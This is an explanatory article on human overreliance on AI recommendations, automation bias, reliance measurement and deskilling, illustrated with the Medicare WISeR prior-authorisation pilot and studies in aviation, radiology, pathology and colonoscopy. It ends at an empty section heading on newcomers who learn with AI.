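# Overreliance on AI decisions, and separate human or conventional routes as a safeguard

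## What overreliance and a separate decision route are

Overreliance on AI means accepting a wrong output when checking it or using one's own judgment would have led to a better decision. It can arise in any organisation where software processes a case file before a person decides the case, as now happens in hospitals, benefit offices, banks and police forces. The usual safeguard is to have a person approve the software's recommendations. A less common one is a redundant decision pathway, or separate route, in which a person, a rule or a conventional system can reach the decision without access to the AI's output.

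A pilot in Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, combines most of these arrangements. The pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), started in six states on January 1, 2026 and covers a short list of non-emergency treatments, such as skin substitutes, electrical nerve stimulation and knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis. Doctors there either ask in advance whether Medicare will pay or have the claim reviewed before payment. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, has assigned the reviews to private technology companies and invited them to use AI.

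Under the procedure in CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the doctor sends a request with the patient's notes, test results and earlier treatments. The company compares the file with Medicare's coverage rules and usually answers within three days. CMS wants approvals to be automatic wherever possible, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with another clinician. If the doctor treats the patient anyway and Medicare denies the claim, both the doctor and the patient can appeal.

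CMS and its critics disagree about how much the clinician's review is worth. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (Newsweek, November 2026) that the companies earn a share of what Medicare saves and lose their payment for a case when the patient wins on appeal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued for records of the pilot, objects that little is known about the AI systems in use and that AI recommendations often sway the people who review them. Other critics, cited in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*, add that clinicians with heavy workloads frequently defer to the AI. CMS responds that a licensed clinician, "not a machine", makes every negative recommendation.

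### Overreliance and related terms

Researchers define overreliance differently. Passi and Vorvoreanu (2022), in *Overreliance on AI*, a literature review for Microsoft, say it begins when users start accepting incorrect outputs. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, say people over-rely when they follow the AI on a problem they would have solved better alone. Suppose the software wrongly recommends refusing a nerve stimulator and the clinician signs the refusal. If she would have approved the device after reading the notes herself, following the AI has deprived the patient of a correct decision. If she would have refused it anyway, her own judgment would not have protected the patient, and only a further check could have helped.

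Under-reliance is the opposite error, rejecting or discounting a correct output. A clinician under-relies when she overrules the AI's sound refusal of a useless operation and Medicare pays for it. Calibrated reliance, which most papers call appropriate reliance, means accepting the AI's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a paper on whether explanations help people use AI advice, gives this as a common definition but notes that the field has not settled on one.

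People can calibrate their reliance on an AI case by case only if something in the file indicates when it is wrong. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise, from random ones, which have no pattern. If all the errors were random, a person could do no better than always follow the AI when it is more accurate than they are on average, and never follow it when it is less accurate.

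Automation bias is the tendency to use an automated cue instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself, whereas overreliance is what happens in a particular case. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe two forms of automation bias, which experimenters also measure separately. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it, as when the clinician overlooks a record of earlier treatment deep in the file. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation although other available evidence contradicts it, as when the clinician has that record open in front of her and still signs the refusal.

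Overreliance can also happen with software that doesn't use AI. Kahn and colleagues count the British Post Office scandal as a case of automation bias. Faulty accounting software showed money missing from branches, and 736 sub-postmasters were wrongfully prosecuted because officials found mass theft easier to believe than a software fault.

Reliance also differs from trust, which is an attitude, because reliance is behavior that others can observe directly. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still follows the adviser's advice as the best option available. Similarly, a clinician with a long queue may have a low opinion of the software but still accept its findings all day.

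### Four outcomes, and the cases that show nothing

To find out whether someone relied on the AI, a researcher has to know what that person would have decided without it. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have the person decide, see the AI's advice, then decide again. Four outcomes are possible when the first decision and the advice differ and one of them is right. The names in the last column follow *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025).

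| First decision | AI advice | Final decision | What the person did | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Kept a right answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Abandoned a right answer | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Accepted a right correction | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Refused a right correction | Incorrect self-reliance (under-reliance) |

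Relative self-reliance is the share of right answers that people keep when the AI is wrong. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong answers that people change to the AI's answer when the AI is right. Both would be 1 under perfect calibration.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that this way of counting mixes up two things: how often people follow the AI, and whether they can tell its good advice from its bad. They define the reliance level as a conditional probability:

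γ = Pr(final decision = AI advice | AI advice ≠ person's own first decision)

In their scheme, a person over-relies when γ is higher than it would be for an ideal decision-maker with the same information. Two people with the same γ can still differ in accuracy, as an invented example shows. Two clinicians each judge 100 requests and disagree with the software on 20. The clinician was right at first in 8 of the 20, and the software in 12. Clinician A keeps 6 of her 8 right answers and accepts 9 of the 12 corrections. Clinician B keeps 3 and accepts 6. Both follow the software in 11 of the 20 disputes, so γ is 55 per cent for each. But A gets 15 disputed cases right and B only 9, fewer than the 12 that the software would have got right alone.

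If the files contained enough information to settle every dispute, the ideal γ would be 12 in 20, or 60 per cent. B therefore slightly *under*-relies by Guo and colleagues' definition, even though she gave up five right answers. Of her 11 errors, one comes from following the software too rarely and ten from following it in the wrong cases, so telling her to trust it either more or less would hardly help.

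The other 80 requests, on which the person and the software agreed from the start, can't be used to measure reliance. If a clinician meant to refuse a request, saw a recommendation to refuse and then refused, the record is the same whether the recommendation influenced her or she ignored it. If she changed her mind after seeing that the software agreed with her, she went against both her own first decision and the recommendation, which is hardly reliance. Schemmer and colleagues therefore leave out both kinds of case.

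Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten use the four outcomes, ten use an older count and two use a third scheme. The older count also treats it as overreliance when a person was wrong, got wrong advice and stayed wrong. Two experiments can therefore report different rates of overreliance for identical behaviour.

Outside the laboratory, there is usually no first decision to compare with. If the recommendation is already on the screen when the clinician opens the file, a 95 per cent agreement rate could come from a clinician who reads everything or from one who reads nothing. Agreed cases can also cause harm even when they are left out of the measurement. If the person and the software independently make the same mistake, the patient gets a wrong answer that calibration would not have prevented.

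### A review step and a separate route

In a review step, a person sees the AI's output first and then approves, changes or rejects it. The UK Home Office describes an example in an explanation published by the ICO, Britain's information regulator. The Home Office's IPIC tool applies business rules to immigration records and recommends a next action, which a member of staff accepts or rejects. The Home Office says that there are no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool.

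The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, is sceptical of that kind of reassurance. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) argues that a process is in effect automated if the operator accepts an output mainly because it came from the system. It borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this, and advises organisations whose staff lean heavily on recommendations to treat the system as if it operated on its own. The same can happen when staff lack authority, for instance when they fear the consequences of overruling a system that later turns out to be right. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) makes the related point that a person can stay responsible for the final decision while the system shifts attention, confidence and responsibility in ways that shape the judgment.

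A separate route reaches its decision without the AI's output. A clinician provides one if she could still decide with that output deleted, using the patient's notes and the coverage rules, and does so before she learns what the software found. If she needs the software's finding to begin, she is a review step, however careful she is. In the decide-first procedure that researchers use to measure reliance, people follow a separate route only until the advice appears.

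A decision route can be more or less separate from an AI system. The EDPS points out that a system which only recommends has already made intermediate decisions, including which data are relevant. A clinician who never sees the recommendation but works from a summary generated by the same software is only partly separate from the system.

### Three jobs for a separate route

One use of a separate decision route is to check the AI. Both routes decide the same case, someone compares the answers, and cases where they disagree get a closer look. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) describes a machine version, in which a system accepts a result only when its redundant components agree, and a user or operator can review the rest. The components in that pattern are identical, which protects against a broken part but not against a flaw that every copy shares. Such a flaw can lead to what engineers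 call a common-cause failure, where one cause makes two supposedly separate routes fail together.

A separate route can also serve as a fallback, replacing the AI when it is unavailable or no longer trusted. In a Microsoft design pattern, the system hands over to a person or another automated solution once its performance or confidence crosses a set threshold. Someone has to build this handover, and the EDPS warns against assuming that a system will pass unusual cases to people on its own, since it may record high uncertainty and still continue.

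WISeR shows how easily a backup way to submit requests can be mistaken for a separate decision route. CMS requires the companies to accept requests by phone, fax and ordinary mail as well as through their electronic portals. Hanson reports that Ohio's portal, due to open on January 5, was still not working a month later. Doctors without a portal could send requests through Medicare's regional claims contractor, but the contractor forwarded them to the same company, so the decision process did not change.

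The remaining job of a separate route is to hear appeals, which the affected person starts. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles that the White House published in 2022, goes further and proposes that people should be able to refuse an automated system from the start and ask for a human alternative. *Operationalizing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2024) adds that asking should be easy and carry no penalty, and that the people who take over should be trained for the task. Appeals can correct wrong refusals, but hardly anyone appeals against a wrong approval. In WISeR, appeals are also limited to denied claims, so a patient who gives up after the refusal and never has the treatment has nothing to appeal.

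A route that does one of these jobs may be useless for another. A small appeals office can correct individual injustices but be unable to handle the full caseload for a week. A second reader who checks a sample of files will find patterns of error but offers no remedy to patients outside the sample.

A separate route doesn't have to be a person either. "Conventional" routes also include fixed rules, instruments, paper records and older software. Microsoft's pattern allows a fallback to "a previous technology". *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions industrial plants where AI controls some units for weeks while separate safety systems still handle emergency shutdowns. A paper ballot that officials can count by hand is another conventional route. Calling a route conventional does not imply that it is good, though. The Post Office's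 accounting system was conventional software, and so are IPIC's business rules.

### Three views of the remedy

Some people want to improve human review. They think better-designed assistance, with suitable training and testing, can get people to reject wrong outputs and accept right ones. Others want a separate route because they think organisations cannot count on people who have already seen the AI's answer, and so must keep some way of deciding without it. A third view is that where the AI decides better than people do, it should decide alone, because a human route adds errors and delay. *In Search of Verifiability* raises this possibility for tasks on which AI performs at a superhuman level.

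The three views part on these questions:

1. Do the two routes fail on the same cases? A second opinion adds little if it is wrong whenever the first one is.
2. Can people take over when the AI fails? Skill loss, a decline in people's ability to do a task unaided after the AI has been doing it for them, may leave a fallback that exists only on paper. An organisation that can no longer decide acceptably without the AI has reached dependence.
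3. Can the law secure a real human decision? A statute can require a clinician's signature on every refusal, but it is much harder to require that she has made up her own mind.

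## Why people defer to automated recommendations

Research on deference to machines began in aviation, where crews used automated systems long before most doctors or caseworkers did. Psychologists have since seen the same behaviour in radiologists, pathologists and people answering quiz questions. They offer several explanations, which are hard to tell apart in an experiment because all of them predict that people will accept an answer without checking whether it is right.

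### A flight simulation with an imperfect aid

*Automation*, Skitka's late-1990s report to NASA on work with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates flew a simulated aircraft on a computer screen. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol for the aircraft continuously lined up with a moving target. At the same time, they had to watch gauges and a map, and press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. There were 100 such events over eight trials of about eight minutes each.

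Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events, and on 6 others it gave a recommendation that the gauges or the map contradicted. It was right on the other 88. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the other instruments were always accurate.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce. Students without it missed only 0.18, so the events were easy to notice for anyone looking. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives. Only one student resisted all six, and 23 per cent followed every one. Yet the group with the aid got more events right overall, averaging 88.67 against 83.68.

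Skitka's averages show how both results can hold at once. Some of the figures below follow from hers by subtraction.

| Events | Score with the aid | Score without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.56 | 5.82 | −2.26 |
| 6 with a wrong directive | 2.08 | about 6 | about −3.9 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

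The aid prevented about eleven errors on the events it handled correctly and caused about six on the rest. These totals depend on giving the unaided students full marks in the third row, where they could not make the error in question, so the comparison may understate the benefit. The comparison also treats all errors as equally serious. The aid's advantage would disappear if the errors it caused were about 1.8 times as serious as those it prevented.

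These students followed the aid even though they put its reliability at about 82 per cent on both counts, well below the true figure. In a later experiment in the same series, adding a second crew member made no difference.

### Attention and the cost of checking

Limited attention is the simplest explanation of the missed events, but it does not fully account for them. On this explanation, a student steering with a joystick cannot watch everything, so after the aid has correctly announced dozens of events, she stops scanning the gauges and waits for the next announcement. That should have left students with the aid more attention for steering, yet they steered no better than the others. They also rated the task as equally difficult and their own effort as equally high. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) also cites earlier research in which automation bias appeared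 although people had only one task.

Errors after wrong directives are harder to attribute to inattention, because each directive told the student which instrument to look at. Some people may not look at the contradicting data, while others look at it but fail to take it in, a finding that the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey discussed in a 2010 review of research on automation. This is a problem for an organisation that relies on a review step, because a log may show that a clinician opened the patient's record but not whether the record influenced her decision.

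Not checking can also be a reasonable use of time. Let *p* be the probability that the output is wrong, *d* the probability that a check would reveal the error, *L* the loss that a correction would avoid and *c* the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile when

p × d × L > c

Suppose, with invented figures, that the software in the Medicare pilot is wrong in one file in 100, that a clinician who reads the whole file catches half of these errors, and that reading a file takes ten minutes. She would correct one decision for every 200 files she read, which would take more than 33 hours. If a new version of the software halved the error rate, each correction would take twice as long. More accurate software therefore weakens the case for checking, and the errors that remain are more likely to get through. The clinician also spends her own time on the check, while most of the loss from a wrong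 refusal falls on the patient.

People seem more likely to defer to an AI when checking or correcting its output takes more effort. In an experiment described in the International AI Safety Report 2026, 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that users defer more as an output becomes harder to verify.

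### Trust in a good record

People also defer because the system has been right before. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Lee and Moray, who found that people compare their trust in the system with their confidence in themselves, and tend to go along with the system when their trust in it is higher.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast imaging, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. Every radiologist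 saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much of the deference came from them.

In Skitka's simulation, students who thought that the aid gave more wrong directives made fewer omission errors (correlation −0.35) and fewer commission errors (correlation −0.44). (One sentence in her text states the reverse, but her table is clear.) The link was fairly weak, and even the sceptical majority followed wrong directives.

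Trusting a system with a good record is sensible as long as the new cases resemble the old ones. In a pathology experiment, Rosbach and colleagues trained a model on images from one collection of breast cancer slides and tested it on images from three collections. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images but made substantial errors on the others, partly because they came from different sources. A pathologist who had seen only the images it handled well would have had good reason to trust it on the rest.

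### Fluent answers and the feeling of knowing

A language model's fluent writing can lead people to trust it without a record of its reliability. People normally encounter fluent, relevant language only when another person has understood them. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) suggest that this leads users to see a mind behind the text even when they know a machine wrote it, a tendency the paper compares to seeing faces in clouds.

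Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how a ready answer affects people who would otherwise admit ignorance. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, and the language model they used almost always got them wrong.

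In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, compared with 6 per cent for participants who could consult the AI. In a replication, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared on the screen whether or not people wanted it, and the figures were 35 and 1 per cent when no money was at stake. People with AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, 9.2 per cent compared with 27.5 per cent across the conditions without payment. Some of them must have given up an answer they knew or could have worked out. They were also far more confident, with an average of 75.9 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 29.6 for people without AI.

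Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough to respond. Their experiments don't isolate this mechanism, and the researchers acknowledge that people might simply trust the AI or find it easier to commit to an existing answer.

The researchers also argue that, because the advice was wrong, following it cannot count as sensible delegation. That seems too strong, because the participants had no obvious way of knowing that the questions had been picked to be ones this model would get wrong. In some later experiments, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, so anyone who thought the AI was more likely than not to be right could expect to gain by repeating its answer. The participants misjudged the AI, but it is less clear that they reasoned badly from what they knew. Nobody has yet tested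 whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. Shaw and Nave add a System 3, artificial cognition outside the brain, which can support the other two or replace them. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people using an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose puzzles have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

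Shaw and Nave controlled whether the AI was right, without the participants' knowledge. Compared with people without AI, participants' accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the AI was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way whatever the AI's overall quality, access to it would raise average accuracy as long as it was right more than about 38 per cent of the time. So "surrender" may be a good policy on average with a strong model, but it leaves people with little protection when the model fails. Those who had consulted a wrong AI were also more confident than people without AI, so they had less reason to recheck their answers.

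### Responsibility that seems shared

A person who approves a recommendation may feel that the system shares the responsibility. Skitka asked her students whether the aid had allowed them to offload responsibility for the gauges and the map. Those who agreed more strongly had made more errors, with a correlation of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. The second was the strongest correlation with any attitude she measured. But the students answered after the flight, so some may have relied heavily on the aid first and only later decided that it had taken over the job.

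At work, the way an organisation assigns blame can add to this effect. Someone who wrongly follows the system has made the same mistake as the system, but someone who wrongly overrules it has to explain the decision alone. The EDPS had the fear of that situation in mind when it warned that staff may lack the authority to disagree.

### How often wrong advice does harm

How often overreliance harms people in ordinary use depends on two quantities:

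rate of harm = Pr(AI wrong and person right) × Pr(person gives way | AI wrong and person right)

When researchers plant errors, they set how often the AI is wrong, so they learn only how often people follow it when it is wrong. The flight simulation, the mammogram experiment, and the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues and by Shaw and Nave all used planted errors. They show that people defer to wrong recommendations, and under what conditions, but a hospital can't use them to estimate its own error rate.

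Incorrect recommendations also lowered the diagnostic accuracy of doctors in a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half of the physicians received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Their diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 73.3 per cent, against 84.9 per cent for those who received unaltered advice. Their preferred diagnosis was right in 76.1 per cent of cases, against 90.5 per cent. About 70 per cent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

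Both groups had access to AI, so the trial doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals that made this comparison. Wrong advice pushed accuracy well below the level people reached alone, while correct advice improved it greatly.

Researchers can better estimate the real rate of harm when the AI's errors come from a working system. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with the AI's estimate visible. They counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent, the threshold for a common DNA test. In about 7 per cent of all AI-assisted assessments, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer when the AI was also wrong. Some of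 these reversals may have been unrelated to the AI, because experts who judge such images by eye don't always give the same answer twice, and a small change is enough to cross the threshold.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, reduced this problem with the decide-first procedure, in which people answer again as soon as they have seen the advice. In their study, 46 physicians made 736 decisions on dermatology questions, with answers and sources from an AI system called CORA. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, as the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. According to the paper's more detailed counts, 17 of those 23 changes (2.3 per cent of all decisions) followed wrong advice. CORA had been right in the other six cases, which suggests that people sometimes change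 a correct answer for reasons of their own.

The rate was even lower in a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). The AI's prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations. Pathologists adopted a wrong prediction to their detriment in 12, which is 0.2 per cent of all observations and one in ten of the wrong predictions. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians deferred to CORA in 17 of the 48 cases (35 per cent) in which they had been right and CORA wrong.

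Differences in how often each AI was wrong probably explain much of the spread from 7 to 0.2 per cent, though the tasks differ too much for a firm comparison. None of the three figures comes from routine work, since the participants knew they were in a study and the researchers chose the cases. Even the lowest rate would matter in a large service. At 0.2 per cent, a laboratory with 100,000 readings a year would have about 200 wrong results that its pathologists would have got right without the AI.

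### When people reject good advice

The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study rejected correct advice from CORA far more often than they were misled by wrong advice. CORA gave the right answer 171 times when a physician was wrong, and the physician rejected it 61 times. Wrong advice led them to abandon a right answer 17 times. They erred at about the same rate in both situations, roughly 35 per cent, but because CORA was usually right, they had many more opportunities to under-rely on it. By the same counts, CORA was correct in 87.5 per cent of the decisions, and the physicians would have scored higher if they had always accepted its answer.

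*Algorithm aversion* is a general reluctance to use algorithms. The term comes from a 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, who found that people lost confidence in a forecasting algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. This finding is compatible with the evidence on overreliance if people react to the errors they notice. People who follow a wrong recommendation often never learn that it was wrong, so the error doesn't reduce their trust, but an obvious mistake may put them off a system that performs better than they do.

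People also tend to undervalue advice from other humans. Studies of advice-taking measure how far someone moves from a first estimate towards the adviser's:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The influence of advice on a person's estimate can be measured on a scale from 0, meaning that they ignored the advice, to 1, meaning that they adopted it completely. According to Rosbach and colleagues, people move about 30 per cent of the way towards the advice on average, although 50 per cent would generally be reasonable when the advice is sound and independent of their own estimate. In a study of general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with AI, the average was about 54 per cent.

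The pathologists gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, a bias towards a number that someone has just seen. However, a careful person would also give about 50 per cent of the weight to a second opinion of similar quality. A fixed weight was still wrong, because the model was much better on some images than on others.

### What makes people rely more or less

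Evidence that seems to support an AI's answer can make people more likely to accept it, whether the answer is right or wrong. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians to judge whether the sources that CORA cited supported its answer. When the physicians were wrong and CORA was right, they accepted the correction in 77 per cent of cases if they thought at least one source supported it, and in 34 per cent if they thought none did. When the physicians were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 cases if they saw support for CORA's answer, but in 23 of 25 if they saw none. It was reasonable for them to consider apparent support, since CORA was right far more often on questions where most of them saw it. But they rated the sources after seeing the answer, so some may have found a source convincing because they already believed the answer.

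Experience makes people less likely to defer, but they still do. Very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists relied less on the AI if they had more years of practice or had been more confident in their unaided estimates. Confidence while using the AI was associated with greater reliance, so an organisation may learn little about the quality of a recommendation by asking the reviewers who approved it how sure they are.

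Temperament and attitudes matter too. In the annotation experiment with 2,784 people, those with a more favourable view of AI corrected fewer of its errors. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that being persuaded was linked more clearly to a low need for cognition, meaning little taste for effortful thinking, than to any other trait on a scale of susceptibility to persuasion.

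Financial incentives for accuracy reduce overreliance somewhat. When Marcoccia and colleagues paid for right answers and charged for wrong ones, participants who could choose whether to consult the AI did so less often, 4.93 times out of six instead of 5.44 in one experiment and 4.53 instead of 5.27 in another. With AI available, the share of right answers rose from 10 to 17 per cent, from 11 to 16 per cent and, when the advice appeared automatically, from 7 to 14 per cent. So people can override the AI when they have a reason to. But participants with incentives still did worse than people without AI, and they rarely said that they didn't know. The sums were tiny, and a professional's licence or reputation might have a larger effect. Shaw and Nave's participants also kept following wrong advice when they had incentives to be accurate.

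The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues set experts a time limit for half of the images. Under the limit, the experts gave up correct answers for wrong AI advice no more often, but when they did, their estimates were further from the truth. They also relied more on the AI in general. Of the earlier studies the paper cites, one found more reliance on automation under time pressure and another found less. A hurried person may accept the machine's answer to save time, or go with a first impression without reading that answer.

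## How reliance becomes dependence

A clinician who follows one wrong AI recommendation can still judge the next case herself. Her organisation becomes dependent only later, when it could no longer make acceptable decisions without the software. This can happen without anyone choosing it, as staff get less practice, newcomers learn the job using the AI, managers plan around its speed, and the organisation stops recording how people decide without it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the loss of practice in industrial plants more than forty years ago.

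### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described plants where automatic controllers handled normal running and a human operator was supposed to take over when something went wrong. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks that nobody knows how to automate, which tend to be the hard ones. Automating the easy tasks also deprives operators of the practice that made the hard ones manageable.

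Operators who mostly watch an automated process can lose their skill at controlling it manually. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, in a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. The sense of timing fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become a beginner again. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Yet operators usually have to take over because something unusual has happened, and they then need more skill than normal.

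Bainbridge also saw that the problem can stay hidden for a generation. Former manual operators supervised the automated plants of her day, which were "riding on their skills". Later operators would not have those skills. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

Her paper is an argument supported by studies of process control, and it gives no rate at which skill declines, but the argument applies fairly easily to office work. If the software in the Medicare pilot approves all the clear requests automatically, the clinicians will see only the doubtful ones and will no longer get the routine cases that teach a reviewer what a sound request looks like.

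### Skill loss among experienced doctors

The most widely discussed evidence of skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

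*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and worked at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower.

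The study is observational, and AI was not the only thing that changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the new patients may have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture. Rates also fell the most at the centres where they were initially highest, which could partly be a return to their normal level after an unusually good period.

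Another reason for doubt is that examinations with AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, also below the 28.4 per cent found before AI was introduced, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. A change in patients or workload could lower both rates, but so could skill loss if AI made up for only part of it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

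Three months is also a short time in which to lose a skill built over an average of 27.6 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off, and they cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when using AI. If so, the problem was attention, which might recover much faster than skill.

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues), tested what happens when doctors stop using AI. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

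| Study and group | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (AI removed) |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (AI removed) |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group. They suggest that any loss may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days during the period when researchers measured their unaided work. But the Norwegian result doesn't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a true fall from 28 to about 23 per cent. By the last phase, the less experienced doctors had been in the study for almost two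 years on average, so ordinary learning could have hidden a decline.

A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, summarised in *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), has the same weakness. It covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies. Doctors with high detection rates kept improving in their unaided examinations, and those with low rates showed no significant change. In *Augmentation or erosion?* (October 2026), José Daniel Sánchez classes the Polish result as a "signal", his term for a finding from a single study or a design open to confounding. That seems about right. The evidence justifies measuring unaided performance, but not assuming that experienced people lose their skill within months.

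The best-known example outside medicine is flying. In a reply to letters about their study, the Polish researchers cite a 2016 paper by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that excessive automation has diminished pilots' manual skills. Manual flying resembles the control skill Bainbridge described, in which timing matters most, so it is a weaker guide to how quickly a caseworker or a radiologist would lose the ability to judge a file or a scan.

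### Newcomers who learn with AI

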